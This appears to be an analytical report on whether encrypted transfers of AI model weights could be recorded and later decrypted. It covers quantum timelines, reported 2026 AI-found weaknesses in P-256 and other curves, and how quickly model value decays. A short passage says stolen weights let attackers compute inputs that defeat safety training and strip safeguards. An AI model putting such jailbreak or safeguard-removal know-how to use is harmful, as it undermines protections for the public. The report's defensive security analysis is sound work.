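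Keeping errors low across hundreds of thousands of qubits and making logical qubits that last are harder than achieving a low error rate in a single gate. Babbush and colleagues say their figure of one error per thousand gates is consistent with a scaled-up version of Google's existing processors. Google's Willow chip has produced a logical qubit that survives more than twice as long as its best physical qubit, which was an important proof that error correction works. But its code distance, which measures how much protection a logical qubit has, was 7, and Gidney's RSA machine needs 25. A hundred weakly protected logical qubits are therefore much further from the goal than comparing 100 with 1,200 suggests.

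The estimates also leave out defects in real chips. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, points out that Gidney assumes a grid with no defective qubits. Manufacturers can't expect to make a perfect chip at that scale, and working around defects takes extra qubits.

If the number of usable qubits doubled every year, superconducting machines would close the 400-fold gap in a little under nine years, around 2035, and neutral-atom machines would close theirs in under six. But there is no good reason to expect such steady growth. Babbush and colleagues argue that progress comes in jumps, when a design overcomes an obstacle such as connecting several chips into one machine. A company might struggle for years and then scale up quickly.

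Public demonstrations that break 32-bit and then 64-bit elliptic curves cannot be relied on to give years of warning. Babbush and colleagues think that a design that has overcome its main obstacles could get from 32 bits to 256 in a short time, and that the leading laboratories may not announce such results at all.

### What experts expect

Michele Mosca surveys quantum researchers every year. For *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, published in March 2026, Mosca and Piani asked 26 experts how likely it is that a quantum computer will be able to factor a 2048-bit RSA key within 24 hours by various dates. The experts chose probability ranges, such as 30% to 70%. Averaging the low and high ends separately gives 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen. The ten-year figure was 19–34% a year earlier, in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024).

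The experts behind these averages disagreed widely. Ivezic (2026) reports, in an article that shares the survey's title, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, that six of them put the ten-year probability above 70%, while seven put it at 5% or less. 24 of the 26 thought such a machine was at least as likely as not within twenty years. Ivezic also notes that the group has shrunk from 37 people in 2023 and includes nobody based in China, and that a few changed answers could move the averages noticeably.

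The survey's dates are probably somewhat too late for recorded weights. The experts answered before the 2026 estimates for elliptic curves and neutral-atom machines came out. They were also asked about RSA, while the encryption of a typical recording depends on an elliptic curve, which a smaller machine can break. The question's 24-hour limit also excludes slower machines that a thief could still use, such as the one Gidney describes, which would take five days.

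The more sceptical view is based on engineering problems. Bill Coish, a physicist at McGill University who took part in the survey, found a serious obstacle in each of the main designs: photonic machines lose photons, superconducting chips are hard to connect well, and atoms are slow. Even so, he expects someone to break RSA within 15 to 20 years. Gidney recommends phasing out vulnerable systems from 2030 because he doesn't want security to depend on progress being slow. He says the recommendation isn't based on expecting a large enough machine by then.

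*Aaronson Warns* (Ivezic, 2026) reports a warning from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that some hardware experts now expect a code-breaking quantum computer sooner, by around 2029. This is second-hand, and people who build quantum computers have often been optimistic about them, but they also know about results that their companies haven't published.

### Three dates for z

In Mosca's inequality, z is the time until quantum computers can break RSA and elliptic curves. No single estimate of z is reliable enough to use alone, so it makes sense to use three, each measured from the end of 2026.

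The early date is 2029, or z = 3. Meeting it would require superconducting machines to grow several hundredfold in three years, or a neutral-atom or cat-qubit design to work almost as well as its supporters hope. In the 2024 survey, even the optimistic average probability of a code-breaking quantum computer within five years was only about 14%. Estimates of the resources needed have fallen a lot since then, so 2029 is more plausible than it was, but still unlikely.

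The middle date is 2036 (z = 10), when the high average in the latest survey reaches about even odds. The low average doesn't reach that level until around 2041, but the survey's focus on RSA and its 24-hour limit are good reasons to prefer the earlier year.

The late date is 2046, or z = 20, though a machine could take even longer. Nearly all the experts think one will probably exist by then, so if it takes until 2046, most of them will have underestimated some obstacle.

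All three dates are for when a machine first works, and the public may not hear about it until later. Most of the 22 experts who answered a question about secret research thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more. A laboratory therefore can't safely wait for an announcement before replacing its key exchange.

### The queue for the first machines

A working quantum computer would not make every recording readable at once. The first one will probably be a single, very expensive installation, and its owner will have many uses for it. Different codebreaking targets will compete for time on it with legitimate work such as simulating molecules and materials.

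Bitcoin is an obvious target for a quantum computer that can break elliptic curves. Babbush and colleagues count about 1.7 million bitcoins in an old type of address that displays its public key, and about 6.9 million in vulnerable addresses of all types. A thief doesn't need to intercept any traffic to attack these addresses, since the keys are on a public ledger, and a single broken key can be worth a large sum immediately. An intelligence agency would also have years of recorded diplomatic and military messages to decrypt.

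The time needed to decrypt recorded model weights depends mostly on the type of quantum computer. At 20 minutes per key, a superconducting machine could break about 70 keys a day. If the laboratory had sent its checkpoint over 64 TLS connections, each with its own key exchange, decrypting the whole file would take about 21 hours. A neutral-atom machine at 10 days per key would need 21 months. An SSH transfer with a new key exchange after every gigabyte would use 2,000 keys, which would take the superconducting machine four weeks and the neutral-atom machine 55 years. Frequent key exchanges could therefore defeat an attacker who has only a slow machine, though they would be a minor obstacle on a fast one.

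Attackers can save some of this work by breaking keys in batches. An earlier design by Daniel Litinski needs about 200 million Toffoli gates to break a single key, but about 50 million per key when it breaks several together. Some of the savings require many more logical qubits, which the first machines are unlikely to have.

A government that wants to keep a code-breaking quantum computer secret has a good reason to leave old bitcoins alone and start with its archive of recordings, so it may decrypt recorded model weights sooner. Decrypting a recording leaves no trace, but stealing the bitcoins would show up on the public ledger. Babbush and colleagues think the world might first learn of such a machine from a theft like this, and targets would then hurry to replace their encryption.

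## The weaknesses that AI models found in deployed cryptography in 2026

The three dates for z all assume that the attacker needs a quantum computer, but new mathematics could break a key exchange on ordinary computers. In September, Pimpale (2026) argued in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption depends on shaky mathematical assumptions and that AI might break it. Less than three months later, two AI companies announced that they had found weaknesses in encryption the internet uses today.

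### What the companies and governments have confirmed

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so fixing them requires replacing the affected cryptography rather than patching a program. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and no effect on NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The findings are unrelated to the results that Anthropic published on 30 November on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards.

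The companies had already reported the weaknesses privately to the US government. On 2 December, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA, and CISA wrote jointly that the discoveries affect "some cryptography currently in use" but pose no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The NSA sounded more worried in a separate release the same day. It called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a significant threat and urged operators of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. It also stated as fact, without giving evidence, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Its earlier guidance with CISA and NIST had said only that they may be.

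Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms in current use. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and said it would remain "the domain of national security". The NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so its confirmation isn't fully independent.

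VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that talks between the laboratories and the government had begun in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that progress on the relevant mathematics was much faster than expected. According to the report, they had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This could mean that they have an attack that takes too much computing power to run, or that they expect their models to find one if they search for longer. VandeHei doesn't make clear which they meant, though the two are very different for anyone who holds a recording.

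### RSA, elliptic curves or both

No official statement names an algorithm, and the two most prominent hints about RSA differ. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048 (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). But Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, advised assuming that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Prince had received a briefing, so his advice carries some weight, though he soon softened it to "follow the NSA guidelines", according to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026). The two positions are compatible, because the newspaper described what the findings do to one key size today, while Prince was telling companies what to prepare for.

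Unlike Shor's algorithm, which breaks both, a new attack on ordinary computers could weaken elliptic curves and leave RSA untouched.

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) thinks this is what happened. He infers a classical attack because the NSA attributes the news to AI companies and mentions no progress in quantum hardware, without which a quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat. The advisory also tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. This singles out the 256-bit curves, but not RSA. Those curves include P-256, a US government standard, and X25519, which was used in the recorded checkpoint transfer.

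The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi objects that the NSA dropped P-256 from its approved list a decade ago, so its absence from the new advisory is weak evidence of a new break. His objection appears in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), a blog post that collects the public evidence. This is a good point, but it doesn't explain why the advisory treats P-256 more strictly than RSA. The advisory prescribes 3072-bit RSA keys and still allows 2048-bit ones where old equipment needs them, but it makes no such exception for P-256, which most engineers considered stronger than 2048-bit RSA before this month.

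Two later pieces of evidence also point to P-256. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, and Google's Chrome browser plans to stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Google is among the companies that briefed the government, and it is unlikely to force such a change on the web at short notice without a reason. The evidence against X25519 is weaker, though int08h mentions one anonymous source who named its underlying curve. The recorded checkpoint would be as safe as before if the flaw is specific to P-256, but a flaw in the general method would affect both curves.

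### How a weakness differs from a practical break

Schneier added that cryptographers call a method "broken" when an attack takes less work than they had believed necessary, even if that work is still too much for anyone to carry out in practice. They measure the work in bits of security. A method with 128 bits takes about 2¹²⁸ steps to break, and each bit fewer halves the number of steps.

*Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) reports an unconfirmed rumour of a faster attack on elliptic curves. Existing attacks take roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of possible keys, while the new one would take roughly the cube root. For a toy curve with a million possible keys, that would mean 100 steps instead of 1,000. For a 256-bit curve, security would fall from 128 bits to about 85, reducing the number of steps by a factor of roughly 7 trillion.

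The attack on P-256 would still take about 5 × 10²⁵ steps. Cook roughly estimates that the energy alone would cost $100 million per key, with a range of $10 million to $1 billion. Cryptographers would consider the curve broken, but ordinary bank customers would not be at risk because the attack would cost more than they own. The same algorithm would leave the larger P-384 curve with 128 bits of security, which is what people thought P-256 had. Whether a weakness makes an attack practical therefore depends on the key size and the target's value.

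The rumour fits the official wording well. Valsorda reads "immediate and widespread" as a hint that the attack may already work but that few organisations could pay for it, and Whitehouse's remark about national security suggests the same. This match doesn't independently confirm the rumour, because whoever started it could have based it on the same statements.

### What such an attack would mean for the recorded checkpoint

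If the rumour is true and covers X25519, each key would cost the adversary about $100 million to break. If the laboratory sent the whole checkpoint over one TLS connection, the adversary would need only one key. A state could afford that, and it is perhaps a reasonable price for a frontier model that is still current. The cost would rise to $6.4 billion for 64 connections, each with its own key exchange, and to $200 billion for an SSH transfer with 2,000 exchanges.

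Splitting the transfer therefore protects the weights much better against this attack than against a fast quantum computer. Someone who has built a quantum computer needs little more than machine time to break each further key, whereas someone using a classical attack that takes a lot of computation might have to repeat almost all of it for every key.

That depends on details that the companies have kept secret. The int08h post asks what an attacker needs besides the public key, and suggests three possible answers, which have very different consequences for recordings:

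- If the attack needs many signatures from one device, it threatens signing keys. Recorded transfers would be safe, because the session key doesn't depend on the signing key.
- If the attacker can do most of the work once, in a huge table that serves for every key on the same curve, the first key is very expensive and the rest are cheap. Splitting the transfer would then help little.
- If the attack needs nothing else and works on every curve, the adversary can start on any key share in the archive, and the cost per key decides which recordings are worth opening.

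The price is also likely to fall. If someone made the rumoured attack a thousand times more efficient, a key would cost $100,000 and the 64-connection transfer would cost $6.4 million. Researchers have often improved attacks after their discovery, and AI models could speed this up. Faster chips would also lower the price, but much more slowly.

### A date that outsiders cannot estimate

Outsiders can roughly follow progress towards a quantum computer by counting qubits and reading resource estimates, but a mathematical attack gives no comparable warning. It may take only one good idea, and outsiders cannot tell whether a laboratory or an intelligence agency is a week or a decade away from it. In Mosca's inequality, z, the time until the encryption can be broken, could be close to zero for a well-funded state but might still be ten years for everyone else.

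Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, speculates that the NSA has long known of a weakness in 256-bit curves and that AI models have only rediscovered it. If so, the NSA and its closest foreign partners could have been decrypting selected recordings for years. Wang's main clue is that the NSA's 2015 list of approved algorithms leaves out P-256, and the algorithms on the list still seem secure. Whitehouse called the discovery new, which counts somewhat against the theory, but the NSA would not necessarily have told its British partner. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that only people with access to classified information can say what the agency knew.

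The behaviour of those who know the details is probably better evidence than the rumours. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to migrate several years from now, but they now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. Soghoian reports that NIST will soon publish a more aggressive schedule for retiring the older methods. The NCSC has kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems. None of them is acting as though recordings would soon be readable everywhere, but the two companies evidently don't want to rely on the old key exchanges for several more years. They might also have hurried for other reasons, such as political pressure or a wish to set an example.

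The early date of 2029 is therefore less of an outlier for recorded weights than it seems from the quantum evidence alone. The public evidence doesn't support replacing it with a precise new date.

### Why old recordings are exposed to every later break

Switching to a new key exchange does not protect traffic that someone has already intercepted, as TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* points out. The adversary can wait for someone else to break the old key exchange and doesn't need to predict how that will happen.

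The break could come from a quantum computer in California, a proof by a Chinese AI model or an academic paper written without espionage in mind. Once the method is public, anyone who kept a recording and can pay for the computation can use it. Having several independent routes also makes a break by any given date more likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a suitable quantum computer by 2036 and, purely for illustration, a 20% chance of an affordable mathematical attack by then. The chance that neither arrives is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so there is a 60% chance that the recording becomes readable.

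Keeping the method secret is thus one of the few ways to protect a transfer after someone has recorded it, so the owners of old secrets have a stake in how governments and laboratories handle the research.

### The dispute over restricting the research

The restrictions began before the public warnings. The int08h post quotes a report in The Information that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff to stop using AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography, such as factoring and discrete logarithms. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause such research and leave further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. It also cites a later Reuters report that Anthropic had been holding back since October and that Google had nearly stopped in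 November. The NSA is now considering permanent rules under which researchers on sensitive projects might need security clearances, the agency would see important findings first, and commercial models would give less help to users looking for weaknesses.

According to VandeHei, one of the government's fears is that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. The laboratories are responsible for their own security. An attack on a widely used curve is much easier to steal than a quantum computer, because a description of the method might fit in a few pages. The risk of a leak also grows as more people work on it.

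Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for foundational work in cryptography, accepts the case for careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. It says that cryptography became strong because researchers openly attacked it, and that adversaries will continue whether or not Americans pause. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the article with approval in their joint statement, even though both have reportedly paused their own work.

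Her view has some historical support. In the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition. The engineer Phil Karn could export a book containing encryption code, but needed a licence to export the same code on a floppy disk. That code was already in print, though, and an unpublished attack that only a few dozen people have seen is easier to contain, at least for a while.

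How much a pause helps depends on how long it delays everyone else and on what was recorded. If rivals would need two more years without stolen American work, the pause gives old recordings two more years of protection. That is a small gain for a state secret that must stay secret for 25 years, but it could cover most of the period in which a recorded AI model is worth stealing. If rivals are only a few months behind, the gain is small for both. A pause also puts future transfers at risk, because laboratories may keep using a key exchange whose weakness nobody on their side has looked for. The argument for restricting the research is therefore strongest for an attack that someone has already found and weakest for methods that no one has yet tested.

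## GPT-4 since 2023: how fast frontier weights lose value

An adversary can keep a recording until someone breaks the encryption, but the model it contains becomes more outdated in the meantime. GPT-4 is the best case for studying this because it was the most capable model available when OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. Suppose, for illustration, that an adversary recorded a transfer of its weights that month and decrypts it in December 2026, more than three and a half years later. The copy's value depends mostly on what else the adversary could get by then, legally and for little money.

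### When free models caught up

The research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original GPT-4 scores 126, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 scores 122.

Open-weight models, which anyone may download, caught up with GPT-4 in a little over a year. Meta's Llama 3-70B matched the June version with a score of 123 in April 2024, 13 months after GPT-4's release, and Llama 3.1-405B passed the original with 129 in July 2024, three months later. The original's score is uncertain, with a range from about 122 to 134, so open-weight models may have passed it somewhat later. They had almost certainly done so by January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scores 140, above that range.

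The free models then became much smaller. Llama 3.1-405B took nearly twice as much computation to train as GPT-4, but Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 131 in March 2025 with about a ninth of GPT-4's training computation. Slightly compressed, it runs on one gaming graphics card. Epoch AI estimated that a single card costing under $2,500 can run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. OpenAI never published GPT-4's size, but outsiders generally assume it has well over a trillion parameters, so the thief would need a server full of expensive chips to run it, and its answers would be worse than those of a free model on a home computer.

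A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a model is good at real work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for anything economically valuable, and that open models became good at many coding tasks only in the summer of 2026. If so, free models were further behind than their scores suggested. But GPT-4 couldn't do most of that work either, so this objection to benchmarks matters more for recent models.

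### What equal performance costs, and when OpenAI retired GPT-4

Someone who only wants to use a model can pay for access by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. GSFM's *Inference Cost Of AI Models With GPT-4 Level Of Intelligence Or Higher* (2026) puts GPT-4's first price at $60 per million tokens and the price of an equally intelligent model in January 2026 at $0.05. That would be a 1,200-fold drop in 34 months. GSFM is an investment firm and gets GPT-4's release date wrong, so its figure is only a rough guide.

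OpenAI's price list is better evidence. In autumn 2026, OpenAI charged $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of its flagship models. OpenAI recommends Luna as the replacement for GPT-4.1, which scores 138 on Epoch's index. Luna is therefore very probably better than GPT-4, and its price is less than a hundredth of GPT-4's at launch.

Estimates of how fast the price falls each year vary widely with the test and the level of performance. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year, while the rate for other milestones ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly declines of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold on two sets of mathematics problems.

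These prices measure what the model is worth to an ordinary customer. A thief may also want the weights to escape OpenAI's control, since OpenAI can refuse dangerous requests, keep logs and close accounts. But running an open-weight model would avoid those restrictions too.

OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT on 30 April 2025, according to Deccan Chronicle's *GPT-4 to Be Replaced by GPT-4o in ChatGPT, Says OpenAI*, but software developers could use it for longer. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 26 March 2026 as the day the original version shut down and 23 October 2026 as the scheduled end of the June 2023 version. A thief who decrypted the weights in December 2026 would therefore have a model that OpenAI no longer sells.

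### How far behind free models are now

GPT-4 kept its lead for over a year, but newer models lose theirs faster. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that since January 2026, open models have matched closed models' scores an average of four months later, a gap of 8 points on Epoch's index. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152 in April 2026, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro passed that level. Epoch AI had measured an average lag of three months in October 2025.

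Four months probably understates the gap that matters for theft, because laboratories have closed models that they haven't released. Developers can also tune a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, though some of the difference may come from hosting companies that run open models badly.

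The lag also depends on which skill is measured and who steals the weights. In hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months, and the British government's AI safety institute found 4 to 7, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). If the thief is the Chinese state, the better comparison is with all Chinese models, open or closed, which have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. All of these lags are under a year, and every likely date for a code-breaking quantum computer is further away than that.

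### What the capabilities index and algorithmic efficiency measure

The best model now scores 174 on the index, according to Globaia, a group that charts Epoch's data. That is 48 points above the original GPT-4, or six times the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the current pace as 14 points per year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points per year.

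The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Old tests become too easy and new ones start out too hard, so no single test covers several years. Ho and colleagues instead fitted one formula to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. On the original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 1.6 and an α of 3, for example, GPT-4 would score 50% and GPT-5 about 96%. Two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through other models tested on both.

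A model's overall score can't describe every skill. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted at coding and worse on a test with images. A thief who wants a single skill might therefore value an old model more or less than its overall score suggests. A gap of 48 points also doesn't translate directly into money or military advantage.

The same data give an estimate of algorithmic progress, meaning how much less computation it takes each year to train a model of a given capability. It rests on a simple relationship:

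C = k × ln(F) + b,

where F is the training computation, k is how much capability extra computation buys, and b is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. They found that better methods raised b by 0.297 per year at the frontier. To reach the same capability a year later, a developer can therefore divide the computation by e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6.

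At that pace, training a model as good as GPT-4 would now take about 1/800 of the original computation. Chip performance per dollar has also risen 49% a year since 2023. A training run that cost $100 million in early 2023 (a round number for illustration) would cost about $30,000 today, so stolen GPT-4 weights would save about that much for someone who knows the current methods.

The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a 50-fold gain each year, mostly because k differs so much between the three families. Google's Gemma 2 27B matched the June 2023 version of GPT-4 a year later with a tenth of the computation, so the bottom of the range is clearly too low. The estimate also leaves out the cost of data and skilled staff, so a thief who lacks those saves more than the computation alone.

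### How quickly customers leave

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured the loss of value more directly. They followed weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch models by changing one line of code. After its first few weeks, a typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue in 12 weeks and kept about 4% after a year. Newer models from rival companies took around four-fifths of the lost share. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of paid revenue in early 2025 and lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release.

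OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold in a typical model's first year, so although the median model still on sale lost share, its income in dollars fell only 8%. But OpenRouter has grown unusually fast. If its revenue had grown only as fast as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, the drop would have been 67–78%.

The decline also varied by use. The half-life was nine weeks in programming and about seven months in role-play. Zhang and colleagues found no decline in translation. An old model could be good enough for an intelligence agency that wants to translate intercepted documents, but the agency could download one rather than decrypt recorded weights.

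Each of these measures implies a half-life, the time in which the quantity falls by half:

| What falls | Pace | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Price of GPT-4's results on science questions (Epoch AI) | 40-fold per year | about 2 months |
| A model's share of revenue (Zhang and colleagues) | by half in 12 weeks | about 3 months |
| Computation to train an equal model (Ho and colleagues) | 6-fold per year | about 5 months |
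| A model's revenue, adjusted for developers' growth (Zhang and colleagues) | 67–78% per year | 5–8 months |
| Price of equal capability across the market (Zhang and colleagues) | 71% per year | about 7 months |
| A developer's lead from know-how (Zhang and colleagues) | 39–50% per year | 12–17 months |

The last row refers to the data, methods and tools that a company carries into its next models. They lose value much more slowly than any single model.

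### A simple half-life model

None of these figures is the value of stolen weights to a thief, which nobody has measured. A simple formula can still show what different assumptions would mean:

value left = 2^(−t/h),

where t is the time from the transfer to the break and h is the half-life. The three half-lives below are illustrative. Six months is close to the adjusted revenue figure, and 12 months is at the fast end for know-how. The slowest, 24 months, is a little slower than the rate at which US government statisticians write off custom software.

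| Half-life (illustrative) | Break after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 12 months | 50% | 12.5% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 24 months | 71% | 35% | 18% | 3% |

For the GPT-4 recording, now 3.7 years old, the formula gives remaining values of 0.6%, 7.5% and 27%. The 27% figure, which assumes a half-life of 24 months, is hard to believe for a model that OpenAI has switched off and that a freely downloadable model can beat. That half-life makes sense only for the parts of a model's value that decline unusually slowly.

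The curve also has the wrong shape for the value of ordinary use. A working copy is valuable because it is better than what the thief could get anyway. That advantage doesn't keep shrinking forever but reaches zero when a free model catches up, which took 13 to 16 months for GPT-4. After that, any remaining value has to come from something other than running the model.

Even a small percentage can be a lot of money. If a new frontier model were worth $10 billion to a hostile state, 3% of that would be $300 million. Low percentages are therefore a better guide to how much damage the recordings will eventually do than to whether anyone will make them.

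### The last vulnerable transfer

Mosca's inequality needs a fixed expiry date, which weights don't have. It makes more sense to ask how old the newest exposed model will be when the encryption breaks. If the laboratory finishes migrating in year y and the break comes in year z, and it sent its latest model just before the migration ended, that model's age is

z − y.

Suppose the break comes at the end of 2029, three years from now, and a model's value has a half-life of 12 months. If a laboratory finishes migrating in mid-2027, the newest exposed model will be 2.5 years old at the break and retain about 18% of its value. If it finishes in mid-2029, the newest exposed model will be six months old and retain about 71%. If the migration is still unfinished when the break comes, the adversary can read the current model, so the half-life makes no difference.

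Older recordings add little to the total risk, because a thief who has decrypted last year's model has hardly any use for the one before it. The age of the newest recording therefore matters most, and adding up the risk from every transfer in the archive would overstate the total.

The laboratory can use Mosca's original formula if it chooses a level of remaining value that it can accept. At 5%, the shelf life x is 4.3 half-lives, because 2 to the power −4.3 is about 0.05. For the three half-lives in the table, x is roughly 2, 4 or 9 years. If migration ends in mid-2027, a break in 2029 would come before the weights had fallen to 5% of their value under the two longer half-lives, and just after that point under the shortest. A break in 2036 would come after that point under all three.

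The migration time y covers only the links that carry weights, so it can be much shorter than the migration of the whole company. A laboratory may take years to update every office printer without exposing a model. But if the newest model goes through one forgotten connection to a rented data centre, y does not end until that connection is migrated.

### What may not decay

Some of what a thief could learn from old weights has little to do with how well the model performs.

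**Design details.** The weight file shows the number of layers in the model, their width and how they connect. In March 2023 this was secret, because OpenAI had declined to publish GPT-4's architecture. Since then, companies such as DeepSeek have published large models together with their designs, so a rival would learn little from GPT-4's today. The file also doesn't contain the training recipe, which is harder to copy. The half-life of 12 to 17 months for know-how is probably an upper limit for what the weights alone reveal.

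Language models memorise some of their training text word for word, including names, addresses and phone numbers. Anyone with the weights can search for such passages without limits or filters. A home address or medical history can stay sensitive for decades, however old the model is. If the model was trained on the public web, most of this text is available elsewhere. The danger is much greater for a version that a company or government has trained on private documents. The weights of that version must stay secret for as long as the documents must, for example 25 years.

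**Attacks on successors.** An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate which inputs make it ignore its safety training, instead of guessing from outside. These inputs sometimes work on related models too. They are most useful against a successor built by further training the same base model. They become less useful as the developer changes the architecture, data and safety methods, so a GPT-4 file would probably help little against GPT-6. Attackers can also practise on current open-weight models.

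**Use without safeguards.** A thief can remove a stolen model's safeguards, but as Semafor points out, people can do the same to open-weight models, so the stolen copy has an advantage only until a free model matches it. In hacking, that would currently take about half a year. But a model that can help someone build a biological weapon in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2036. If governments or companies stop the release of open models above some level of danger, free models would no longer catch up, and a stolen one could stay uniquely useful for years. This is the most serious exception for public safety, and it depends on future release policy, which nobody can predict.

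A laboratory may keep its strongest model unreleased, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the ones that found the new weaknesses in cryptography. Such a model starts out ahead of anything on sale, and if the lead is nine months, a thief has roughly nine extra months before public models catch up. A model trained for a narrow purpose, such as finding flaws in a particular military system, could stay useful as long as that system is in service.

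These exceptions matter very little in December 2026 for the original GPT-4, which OpenAI trained for general use and sold widely. Researchers and historians would be interested in the file, but a hostile state would probably have better uses for its first quantum computer.

### Long-lived assets, or too short-lived to matter

Most frontier model weights lose their value too quickly to need decades of secrecy. A 25-year secrecy period would protect GPT-4 until 2048, although free models passed it in 2024. Zhang and colleagues found that developers stop serving a typical model after 16 months, when its share of revenue is down to about 1% of its peak. OpenAI will follow the same schedule with GPT-5, which it released in August 2025 and will shut down on 11 December 2026. Companies that sell encryption often list model weights among long-lived secrets, next to health records and state secrets,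 usually arguing that a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. But training cost is a poor guide to how long weights must stay secret. Long-term secrecy is reasonable only for the exceptions, mainly private training data and specialised models.

The opposing argument, that weights lose value too fast for late decryption to matter, is nearly right for weights recorded today and decrypted by a quantum computer in 2036. It is much less convincing if the encryption is broken early. With a half-life of 12 months, a model keeps half its value after a year, and a well-funded state may be less than a year from an expensive mathematical attack.

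Old recordings of model weights become harmless if the weights lose value quickly, but a laboratory that keeps using a vulnerable key exchange sends a new model through it every few months. Whenever that key exchange is broken, the newest recording will contain a recent model. The fast loss of value gives a laboratory more time to migrate to post-quantum cryptography, but it still has to migrate.

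### If progress slows, one laboratory pulls ahead or chips stay scarce

All these half-lives come from a period of unusually fast progress. At 14 points per year, the 8-point gap between closed and open models equals about seven months of progress. At 6 points per year, the pace of models without reasoning, it would equal 16 months, about as long as GPT-4 kept its lead. Ho and colleagues mention slower growth in computing power as one possible cause of slower progress. A slowdown would lengthen the half-life of stolen weights, but probably not by enough to make a ten-year-old recording valuable, because followers can keep improving after the leader has stalled.

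Ho and colleagues also consider the opposite case, in which AI systems speed up AI research. If one laboratory used this to pull years ahead of everyone else, a thief could gain from a model that its owner had long since replaced. Old weights help a rival as long as their age is less than the rival's lag. China is about seven months behind, so a three-year-old recording doesn't help it. If the lag grew to four years, the same recording would save it a year of work. Current measurements don't point to a lag of that size, but they cover only a few years and leave out unreleased models.

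Limits on exports of AI chips make a fresh copy of a frontier model's weights more valuable to China than to a thief with plenty of chips. A country without enough chips to train a frontier model may still have enough to run one, so stolen weights would let it skip training. If the limits also slow its own model development, it falls further behind and the stolen weights stay useful for longer.

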